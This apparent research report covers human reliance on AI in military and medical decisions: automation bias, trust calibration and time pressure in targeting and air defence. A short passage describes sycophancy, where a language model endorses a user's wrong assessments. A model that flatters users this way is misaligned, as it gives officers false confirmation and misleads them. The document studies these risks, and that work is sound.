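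In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked separately at right and wrong advice. They ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which people could check the recommendation by looking carefully at the picture.

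The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public.

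The cadets' advantage seems real, but its cause is unknown. The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain it. Their analysis gives little support to the AI explanation, because knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once they accounted for West Point membership. The cadets were much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%, but practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice either. The public had also answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools.

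The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation. The participants were also cadets at computers, who knew that nobody would die if they were wrong.

### Wrong advice from language models

Medical researchers have run some of the most realistic recent experiments. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

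Physicians offered error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Consulting the AI was voluntary, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did so. The gap is an average over all six cases, only three of which had errors, so the loss on those three was probably larger.

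However, the comparison group received correct recommendations, which may have raised its scores and accounted for part of the gap. The trial shows that wrong advice led to lower scores than correct advice, but because no group worked without AI, it does not show how much worse wrong advice is than no advice.

Clinic records give some idea of how often people follow harmful machine advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a review of 1,469 patient records from 16 clinics in Kenya, where a language model commented on clinicians' notes. The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final record. That implies a catch rate of about 42%, although clinicians may have omitted some of the advice without recognising it as harmful. The tool also fully corrected risks in the clinicians'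 own notes in 118 encounters, so switching it off would have meant losing those corrections.

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, researchers could not tell the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but it does not show how many wrong recommendations they would have caught.

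### Why people catch fewer errors when the machine is reliable

Making a machine more accurate may not reduce automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that participants made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Operators likely check a reliable tool less because they rarely find errors. An operator who puts considerable effort into checking 200 recommendations and finds nothing wrong learns that the effort was unnecessary. An unreliable tool gives operators errors to find, which maintains both their habit of checking and their skill at recognising mistakes.

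Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, directly tested the effect of an AI's record of being right. In their first experiment, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time with some students and half the time with others. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the model always argued against the student's original answer. When it argued for a false answer, it persuaded 96% of the students for whom it had always been right and 71% of those for whom it had been right half the time.

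Those figures come from only 45 students, and each had felt particularly unsure about the fifth question. It was therefore reasonable for them to accept correction from an adviser with a perfect record. The result is better evidence that a good record leads people to catch fewer of an adviser's errors than that the students' trust was irrational.

Experts can be misled in the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly. No group saw a less credible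 system, so the experiment cannot show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed to the drop in accuracy.

A more accurate machine can be safer even if its operators catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a targeting tool makes ten errors per 100 recommendations and its operators catch seven, so three get through. Engineers then improve the tool until it makes one error per 100, and the operators, who now rarely see a mistake, catch only one in five. On average, 0.8 errors now get through per 100 recommendations, down from three.

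An improved tool can cause problems if commanders still count on operators to stop most errors. They might use it for five times as many targets, in which case four errors would get through where three did before. They might also use it for more dangerous decisions, reasoning that a person approves each one. The remaining errors are also likely to involve unusual situations, which operators will have had little practice handling.

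### Algorithm aversion

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject automated advice in favour of their own judgement despite evidence that the advice is better. Ignoring a correct missile warning because of last week's false alarms may be as deadly for a crew as believing a wrong all-clear.

People seem most likely to be averse to automation when they have seen a system fail. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which distrust grew after a failure even when the system was normally very reliable. Confidence in their own ability also makes people less willing to take advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with the least background in AI were somewhat less willing to follow it than those with a moderate background. Participants were asked to identify aircraft, and they changed their answers more often when the aircraft was harder to identify.

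Attitudes may also depend on the kind of machine. Jones and colleagues found little aversion to language models. Participants relied on them heavily from the start, and did so less only when there was evidence of mistakes. In the fourth experiment, participants accepted a language model's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time.

The West Point study may overstate how common aversion is. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report rates of about 44% for the cadets and 45% for the public, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. But the number of rounds behind these percentages is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant who was already right and had no reason to switch. If so, the true rate of aversion was much lower, and the two groups may have differed.

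The same paper cites the USS Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion because its crew rejected correct output from the Aegis system. The example is questionable because sailors who misread the display may not have distrusted the computer.

Testers need to measure both how often operators accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones, because an operator who rejects every recommendation would catch every wrong one but get no benefit from the machine.

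### Which remedies have measured effects

Teaching people about automation bias has only partly helped. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students flew the simulator alone or in pairs, with six chances to make a commission error. Those with ordinary training made an average of 3.84. Those who also learned about omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, made 2.59. Telling students only that they must verify the aid's instructions had no reliable effect. None of the training reduced omission errors, perhaps because it is easier to remember to check a message than to notice that one is missing.

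General training in AI has weaker support. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output, but the planted errors still hurt their performance. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. Expertise in the task looks more promising. The most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions, although they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that more advanced training was strongly protective, but the sample was so small that the result needs confirmation.

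The evidence that accountability reduces automation bias is mixed. When Mosier and colleagues made professional pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more inclined to feel accountable.

In Skitka's experiment, pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone, though the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve. This gives militaries reason to doubt that a second signature is an independent check.

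Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference in the same experiment. Explanations of the machine's reasoning do not reliably help either, and according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Skitka's engine scenarios suggest that a display should put the contrary evidence beside the recommendation and state how reliable each source is. This worked in a written exercise but would need testing with busy operators.

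People need to check the machine's output, but it is difficult to get them to do so. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based hiring, found that how thoroughly people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns of prescribing errors, found that people made both omission and commission errors, and that neither interruptions nor more complex tasks changed the number of errors. It concluded that the remedies tested up to then, including those aimed at verification, had achieved little.

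Immediate feedback has a clearer effect. Across the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who learned the right answer after each conversation accepted advice from a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and from a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, people accepted the wrong model's advice more often than the accurate one's, 48% of the time against 38%. Combat seldom provides such feedback, since an operator may not learn for days what a missile hit. Instructors can provide it in a simulator, where they know the right answer for every track.

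## Miscalibrated trust: when confidence does not match reliability

Miscalibrated trust is a broader problem than automation bias. It occurs when an operator expects more or less of a machine than its reliability in the situation justifies. A crew that trusts the machine too much is more likely to fire at a false track, and a crew that trusts it too little is more likely to ignore a real missile. A crew can also trust a machine about the right amount on average but trust it at the wrong moments.

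### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the research uses definitions from *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See. They define trust as an attitude, roughly a person's expectation that a machine or another person will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, or what the person does with the machine's advice. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and the person's confidence in their own skill.

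Two air-defence operators might each rate their trust in a track classifier at five out of seven, yet rely on it differently. One checks the flight schedule before accepting a hostile label. The other, who may have more tracks to handle or a commander who dislikes delay, accepts it at once. Only the operator who checks will discover that the track is a scheduled transport.

In the West Point experiment on aircraft identification, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured trust in AI on a scale from 0 to 1. The cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59, but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Individual trust scores did not predict who followed it either.

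Calibration is how closely people's trust matches what the machine can do. Lee and See associate overtrust with misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to notice that the navigation system was malfunctioning, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust leads to disuse, in which people reject automation that would have helped them.

Two further measures show whether trust is right in particular cases. The first, resolution, is how far trust changes when reliability changes. For example, a tool used equally often in clear weather and dust might be right 95% of the time in clear weather and 65% in dust. An operator who always expects it to be right 80% of the time is correct on average, but trusts it 15 points too little in clear weather and 15 points too much in dust.

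Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. In 2003, Patriot crews had good reason to trust the system to detect ballistic missiles, but much weaker reason to trust its symbol for anti-radiation missiles, which appeared on the same screen. A crew whose trust had high functional specificity would have trusted the two outputs differently. If that trust also had high temporal specificity, it would have changed as conditions changed.

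### False alarms among 41,000 sorties

An alarm's reliability depends on how common the threat is as well as on how good the machine is. Take the 41,000 coalition sorties and nine ballistic missiles of the 2003 invasion, and suppose a warning system detects all nine missiles but misreads one friendly sortie in 1,000 as a missile. The calculation goes as follows:

- False alarms: 41,000 ÷ 1,000 = 41
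- Real alarms: 9
- Share of alarms that are false: 41 ÷ (41 + 9) = 82%

This system classifies 99.9% of friendly sorties correctly, but if operators believe every alarm, they will be wrong more than four times in five. The table shows how often they are wrong at different error rates.

| Hypothetical rate at which the system misreads friendly sorties | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
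|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 0.4 | 9 | 4% |

These error rates are hypothetical, so the results do not estimate Patriot's performance. Not every sortie passed a battery, which would reduce the number of false alarms, though some aircraft may have passed several.

More generally, if *N* friendly aircraft and *M* missiles appear, and the system misidentifies a share *f* of the aircraft as missiles and detects a share *d* of the missiles, then the share of alarms that are false is *fN* ÷ (*fN* + *dM*). With perfect detection (*d* = 1), most alarms are false whenever *f* is greater than *M* ÷ *N*, which here is nine in 41,000, or about one in 4,600.

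A crew should not simply ignore alarms that are 82% false. Suppose it has no time to check and must fire at all 50 tracks or none. Firing would destroy 41 friendly aircraft and stop at most nine missiles. It is better only if letting a missile through is more than about 4.6 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. That might be true if the missile is heading for a crowded headquarters, but not if it is heading for empty desert. At an error rate of one in 10,000, firing is better unless shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than about twice as bad as letting a missile through.

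### Why one machine deserves different levels of trust

A crew can be right to trust an alarm almost completely in one hour and hardly at all in the next, even though the system has not changed. Suppose nine enemy missiles arrive within an hour while 100 friendly aircraft are flying. If the system mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, the crew should expect 0.1 false alarms alongside nine real ones, so about 99% of alarms will be real. If the enemy then runs out of missiles, every later alarm will be false. The crew therefore needs to know about the enemy's remaining missiles to judge how much to trust an alarm.

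The system's two outputs also deserve different levels of trust. Because the imaginary system never misses a missile, a track it labels friendly is never a missile. An operator who trusts both outputs equally will probably trust the friendly labels too little and the alarms too much.

Average accuracy is particularly misleading when errors cluster in one class of object. Suppose a targeting tool classifies 10,000 vehicles, including 100 ambulances, and gets 9,900 right, for an accuracy of 99%. If 60 of its 100 errors are ambulances labeled as military trucks, it correctly classifies only 40% of ambulances but about 99.6% of other vehicles. An operator who expects 99% accuracy will greatly overestimate the tool's reliability on ambulances, where errors matter most. Even a long period of successful use may not correct this, since most days will include few ambulances.

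Testing cannot reveal every cluster of errors in advance. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, states that AI models in service are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data and behave unexpectedly. A reliability figure therefore needs a description of the test conditions.

Trust in "AI" as a whole is an even poorer guide to whether a particular system is reliable. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that military AI covers so many kinds of system that criticisms of one often do not apply to another. One of its examples is MetaConstellation, a product of the software company Palantir, which combines models that detect vehicles in images with others that search text for intelligence, and lets users ask questions in ordinary language. An analyst may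 learn from experience that the vehicle detection works well, but that is little evidence that the written answers are accurate. Because both functions share an interface, the analyst can easily carry trust over from one to the other.

### What US officers trust

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran two survey experiments in October 2023 with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a scenario to estimate the effect of each. Each officer read nine scenarios about a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it from one to five. Lushenko's *Trust but Verify*, published by the Modern War Institute, reports that nearly 100 officers provided more than 800 ratings.

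The table gives the main effects after Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Feature of the technology | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian casualties | 0–2 casualties | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

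It made no clear difference whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or which other countries had adopted it.

The effect of precision is some evidence of resolution, since officers trusted more accurate systems more. But civilian casualties had nearly three times the effect, and international regulation does not by itself make a classifier more accurate. The officers' ratings seem to reflect both whether they approved of the technology and whether they expected it to work. The officers also did not use an actual system, so the experiment cannot show whether their trust would have matched a real system's reliability.

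One officer wrote of strike systems without an accountable human, "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy". This could mean that the system classifies 95% of friendly sorties correctly or that 95% of its alarms are real. Over 41,000 friendly sorties, the first would produce 2,050 false alarms, while the second would produce fewer than one false alarm for every nine real ones. An officer needs to know which figure "95%" refers to before deciding how much to trust the system.

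In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students at civilian universities to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission. This suggests that the people who will operate a system may have lower standards for it than their commanders. The result is compatible with the West Point findings, which compared cadets with civilians and measured how participants used advice.

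The other October survey, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), measured trust and support separately. Officers received randomly assigned scenarios in which AI worked at the tactical or strategic level, under human or machine oversight. Compared with a baseline group, trust was 18.8% lower for strategic AI under machine oversight and 10.5% lower for strategic AI under human oversight. For tactical AI under machine oversight, support was about 6.5% above the baseline, and officers supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests they may feel obliged to accept it. If so, they could field systems they distrust, and their crews would have to rely on those systems.

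Both groups were convenience samples of officers Lushenko could easily reach, so the percentages may not apply to the whole US military.

The West Point cadets were more willing to change their answers when told that the adviser was well tested. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin interpret this as a sign of good calibration. However, the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the description had no bearing on its accuracy. The cadets responded sensibly given what they knew, but the result shows only that a claim about reliability influenced them, and a manufacturer's exaggerated claim might have had the same effect.

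### Displayed confidence

Many AI systems display a confidence score with each output. The scores are calibrated if, for example, answers scored at 80% are right about 80% of the time. Neural networks are often overconfident, so an operator who takes the scores literally will trust them too much.

People can learn to correct for an AI's miscalibrated confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people watch coloured dots for a second, then showed them an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. Participants judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told whether it was. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. For one group, the AI was so overconfident that answers with about 75% confidence were as likely to be wrong as right. In the first ten of 50 rounds, participants in this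 group judged the AI correctly 55% of the time and accepted 62% of its wrong answers. In the last ten, they judged it correctly 87% of the time and accepted 19% of its wrong answers.

Li and Steyvers describe how people interpret the display with this equation:

log(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

Here *c* is the confidence the AI displays, and *v* is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right. *b* is the person's baseline trust, and *w* is how strongly they respond to changes in displayed confidence. When *b* is 0 and *w* is 1, the person takes the display literally. A *b* that is too high corresponds to overtrust in Lee and See's sense, while a *w* near zero means poor resolution, because the person trusts low-confidence answers about as much as high-confidence ones. Participants began with a positive *b*, believing that the AI was right about 65% of the time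 when it displayed 50%. After each round, the model adjusts *b* and *w* in proportion to how far the person's expectation was from the truth.

People found learning much harder when the researchers reversed the display, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% did not learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Their *w* ended close to zero, so they had stopped using the confidence score without working out that it was reversed. A military operator could face a similar problem if a model gives its highest confidence scores to a type of decoy that it reliably misidentifies.

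Correcting the confidence a system displays may not by itself change how people act. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, 150 people used rain forecasts to decide whether to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people approved or refused loans. Calibrating the rain model reduced the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy from about 9 percentage points to less than 1, but people followed its predictions about as closely as before.

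Participants followed the predictions more closely when the researchers also adjusted the displayed numbers for how people perceive probabilities. People tend to treat a very likely event as less likely than it is, so the display might show 90% for a true probability of 80%. Participants' stated trust did not change significantly, which is direct evidence that a display can change reliance without changing reported trust. The method would be risky for a weapon, though, because an operator who took the inflated number literally would be overconfident, and so would another headquarters that received the number and took it literally.

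### Explanations, fluent language and sycophancy

Explanations of an AI's advice often raise operators' confidence without helping them tell good advice from bad. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction and finally its explanation. Their average confidence rating rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation, but they were no more accurate than with the prediction alone. The increase is small, and the study's statistics suggest that it had only about 27 participants.

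*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth and colleagues, 2024) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), these experiments had 301 participants, and the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A staff officer could easily overestimate the accuracy of an intelligence summary in the same way, since a model can write equally polished paragraphs about a well-documented unit and one it has almost no information about.

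The wording of explanations can also help. When Smyth and colleagues changed the explanations to match the model's actual confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they distinguished better between right and wrong answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether they changed their answers, but its effect depended substantially on the quality of the explanation. It also cites research in which explanations improved reliance by showing where and why the AI might fail. For a targeting tool, "the image is blurred and I have seen few vehicles of this type" would probably be more useful than a paragraph defending the classification.

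Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user, can mislead an officer who takes the agreement as independent confirmation. Suppose an officer is 70% sure of an assessment and a model agrees with it. If the model endorses 95% of correct assessments and 10% of wrong ones, the officer's confidence should rise to about 96%. If it endorses 90% of wrong ones instead, the officer's confidence should rise only to about 71%. An officer who consulted the two models only when his assessments were correct would see no difference between them, because both endorse 95% of correct assessments.

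Some older evidence suggests that people welcome software that resembles them. Lee and See describe research in which dominant users preferred a computer that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this". The research examined acceptance and personality, not agreement with users' mistakes, so it only partly supports the worry. It does suggest that user satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a military assistant deserves trust.

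### Undertrust

Distrust can leave useful tools unused. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit of installing them. Thom Hawkins, an Army project officer for AI, warns in an essay for the Modern War Institute that distrust of military software wastes public money on systems nobody will use.

Frequent false alarms cause distrust, which can lead crews to miss threats. In the example with 41 false alarms and nine real ones, suppose the alarms come in random order. A crew that checks the first eight has nearly a one-in-five chance of finding only friendly aircraft. It may then decide that the system is useless, although the next alarm still has about a one-in-five chance of being a missile. If the crew then ignores half of all later alarms at random, it will miss about half of the remaining missiles.

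People may also reject good advice because they overrate themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence relied too little on AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each additional point of confidence people had before seeing the AI's prediction reduced their odds of adopting a conflicting prediction by about 42%. Resisting the AI was sensible if the confident people were usually right. An experienced crew may therefore be better at catching a machine's errors in familiar situations but slower to accept a correct warning in a new one.

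Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that their experiment could not fully separate people's distrust of the machine from confidence in their own first answer. They also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. This could make undertrust harder to notice. A wrongly fired missile leads to an investigation, while an analyst who dismisses a correct warning about a hidden launcher may never learn of the mistake unless the launcher is used.

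### Is trust too vague to test?

Researchers disagree about what trust is. Lee and See found definitions that treated it as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable or a form of behaviour. Lushenko calls it "a highly contested concept" and defines it as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. This definition combines the expectation and the decision, which Lee and See keep separate. Since deaths result from relying on a system, a sceptic could reasonably propose dropping the word "trust" and measuring only reliance.

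Much of the evidence supports the sceptic. Trust scores did not predict who followed wrong advice in the West Point study, and Nizri and colleagues changed people's decisions without changing their stated trust. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. A military that selected operators for low scores on that questionnaire might have chosen people who missed more failures.

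Testers can see whether an operator relies on a system without knowing why. An operator may ignore an alarm because of past false alarms, because there is no time to respond or because a commander has ordered the crew to hold fire. The behaviour is the same in each case, but only the first operator would benefit from learning that the manufacturer has fixed the classifier. Testers also cannot reliably predict from an operator's behaviour in one set of conditions how the operator will behave in another, unless they know what the operator expects the machine to do.

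Many trust questionnaires are too general to show whether people's confidence in a machine matches its reliability. In the West Point survey, cadets and the public had almost the same overall score but differed on whether AI is more accurate than people. Among the public, those who agreed that it is outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed led by 6.9 points. A more useful question would be "Out of ten alarms like this one, in these conditions, how many would be real?" Testers can compare the answer with the machine's record.

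Even a specific estimate of a machine's accuracy does not always predict whether people will follow its advice. The students in Skitka's study underestimated their automated aid's accuracy and still followed most of its wrong recommendations. Evaluators should therefore judge whether a crew can use a machine safely by how the crew relies on it. They should still ask about trust, because the questions take little effort and the answers can help explain whether a crew that fails needs better information about the machine, more time or different orders.

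## Compressed decision tempo: too little time to check

An operator whose trust in a machine is well calibrated may know that a recommendation needs checking and still have no time to check it. Decision tempo is the rate at which people must make decisions, compared with the time an independent check of each one needs. A check is independent if it draws on evidence other than the machine's own output, such as a flight schedule or a recent photograph. A simple ratio expresses the comparison:

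*r* = time available for each decision ÷ time an independent check takes

When *r* is at least 1, operators can check everything. When it is below 1, tempo is compressed. At 0.25, for example, they can check one decision in four, or give every decision a quarter of the attention it needs. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute. If a radio answer from battalion headquarters would have taken three minutes, *r* was about 0.33.

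A fast tool does not by itself shorten the time officers have to check its output. It may produce a target list in ten seconds, but if the strikes are a week away, officers will have plenty of time to check the list. A fast tool can even raise *r* by finding in seconds a photograph that an analyst would have spent an hour looking for.

Workload, the total amount of work people have to do, is also separate from decision tempo. Patriot crews had little to do for nearly all of a shift, but far too little time in the one minute that mattered. Stress is separate too, because it is a state of the person. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of AI for emergency medical crews, cites research in which people under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated less well and remembered less of the case. Stress can therefore spoil a check even when an operator has time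 to make it, and a calm operator can still have too little time, such as one minute for a check that takes three.

### The arithmetic of 1,000 targets

The United States began an air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly thanks to AI.

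A day has 86,400 seconds, so one person approving 1,000 targets in a day would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty reviewers dividing those targets among themselves would have about 29 minutes per target. In general, *n* reviewers who divide *N* targets over a period *T* can spend *nT* ÷ *N* on each.

Whether 29 minutes is enough depends on how thorough the check is. Suppose a full check takes four analyst-hours, because someone must find recent images, look for civilians nearby and compare the results with other intelligence. Checking a thousand targets in a day would then take 4,000 analyst-hours, which would require about 167 analysts working around the clock, or 500 working eight-hour shifts. The table compares this with a quicker, 20-minute check, and both times are illustrative.

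| Reviewers working all 24 hours | Time per target | *r* for a four-hour check | *r* for a 20-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 0.006 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 0.12 | 1.4 |
| 167 | 4 hours | 1.0 | 12 |

An average *r* slightly above 1 still leads to long waits, because targets tend to arrive in bunches. Suppose one reviewer needs exactly 10 minutes per target, and targets arrive at random, every 11 minutes on average. The reviewer can keep up overall, but by standard queueing theory each target waits an average of 50 minutes before its check begins. A commander who wants an answer within half an hour will often have to act before the check is finished.

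Extra reviewers can shorten a queue of decisions, but they do little to help with a single urgent one. For example, ten more soldiers beside the Patriot operators would not have made headquarters answer faster.

### A strike rate is not a review rate

This arithmetic can mislead when applied to the first day of a war. Air-defence sites and weapons factories seldom move, so planners may have vetted many of them months or years before. Ten analysts working eight hours a day could spend four hours checking each of 1,000 targets in 50 working days. The number of targets struck in 24 hours is therefore, by itself, very weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed them.

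Early vetting goes out of date. A building's use may change after the last check, as happened with the Iranian school at Minab. Planners who vet early still need time for a shorter second check just before the strike.

The objection is also weaker for a long campaign. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. At four hours per target, checking them all would require 57 analysts working at any given time, day and night. Some of these targets must have been new. Klare writes that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, can review damage reports after a strike and produce new target lists within minutes. Calculating *r* would require knowing how many targets were new each day, how many people reviewed them and how long a proper review took.

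Official statements about speed do not include those numbers. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. Much of this saving may be harmless. Stanley says analysts used to switch between eight disconnected screens, and ending that removes no safeguard. But he does not separate the time saved on moving information from any time saved on checking it.

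### How a lack of time defeats a check

Most simply, people who are short of time skip the check or shorten it until it is useless. *From 911 to Hospital* cites studies in which people relied more on an AI's suggestions when they had little time to look at the problem first, and followed them less blindly when they had enough time after seeing them.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested how time pressure affects experts' use of AI advice. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The experts did half of the images under a time limit, and relied on the AI's estimates significantly more for those. They dropped a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI about 7% of the time. The time limit did not make this more common, but it did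 make the resulting estimates less accurate. The AI still improved performance overall and made up for some of the harm that time pressure did to experts working alone.

Other studies found the opposite. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied on automation less when time was critical. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which also concerns emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. They were more likely to accept the advice when they had more time. One possible explanation for much of this evidence is that hurried people stay close to whatever they saw or decided first. If so, an air-defence operator who sees the label "hostile" before looking at the track would tend to keep the label, while one who has already judged the track friendly might ignore a correct warning.

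Designers can protect operators' independent judgment by asking them to decide before they see the machine's advice, but *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* cites research in which showing the advice first led to faster decisions under time pressure, with about the same accuracy.

Approval can also become a habit. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a hypothetical operator who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire and has seconds to confirm what the system has already detected, tracked and classified. The essay warns that the click may "become a ritual". Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, quoted by Klare, similarly worries about approval as "a mere formality". The habit may well outlast the shortage of time. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of targets in seconds each may keep approving them that quickly on a quiet day, when *r* is far above 1.

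The Small Wars Journal essay also questions whether the final click is the right place to look for human judgement, since a commander may already have set the area, the rules of engagement, the types of target and the level of confidence the machine must reach. This is reasonable, and good limits can prevent many errors without anyone hurrying, but only errors that somebody foresaw. For example, the engineers who wrote Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles also used their judgement in advance, but a descending Tornado met those criteria.

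Finally, a check can prevent a strike only if someone notices the problem and tells a person with the authority to stop the strike, and that person's order reaches the weapon in time. If a missile launches after four minutes, an analyst who finds the mistake after five is too late to stop the launch. The cease-fire order on USS Gettysburg came too late to save the first jet.

Much depends on what the system does while people hesitate. Patriot's semi-automatic mode held fire until the operator acted, but its automatic mode fired unless the operator intervened, so an operator who was still thinking had in effect consented.

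### USS Vincennes: enough time to read the altitude

On 3 July 1988, the crew of USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after misreading correct data from the ship's Aegis system. The cruiser was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an attacking F-14 fighter. According to the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

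Time pressure explains some of what followed. The captain believed a fighter was approaching, so he could not wait long for confirmation from outside the ship. The aircraft did not respond to the crew's radio warnings, and he had little time to work out why.

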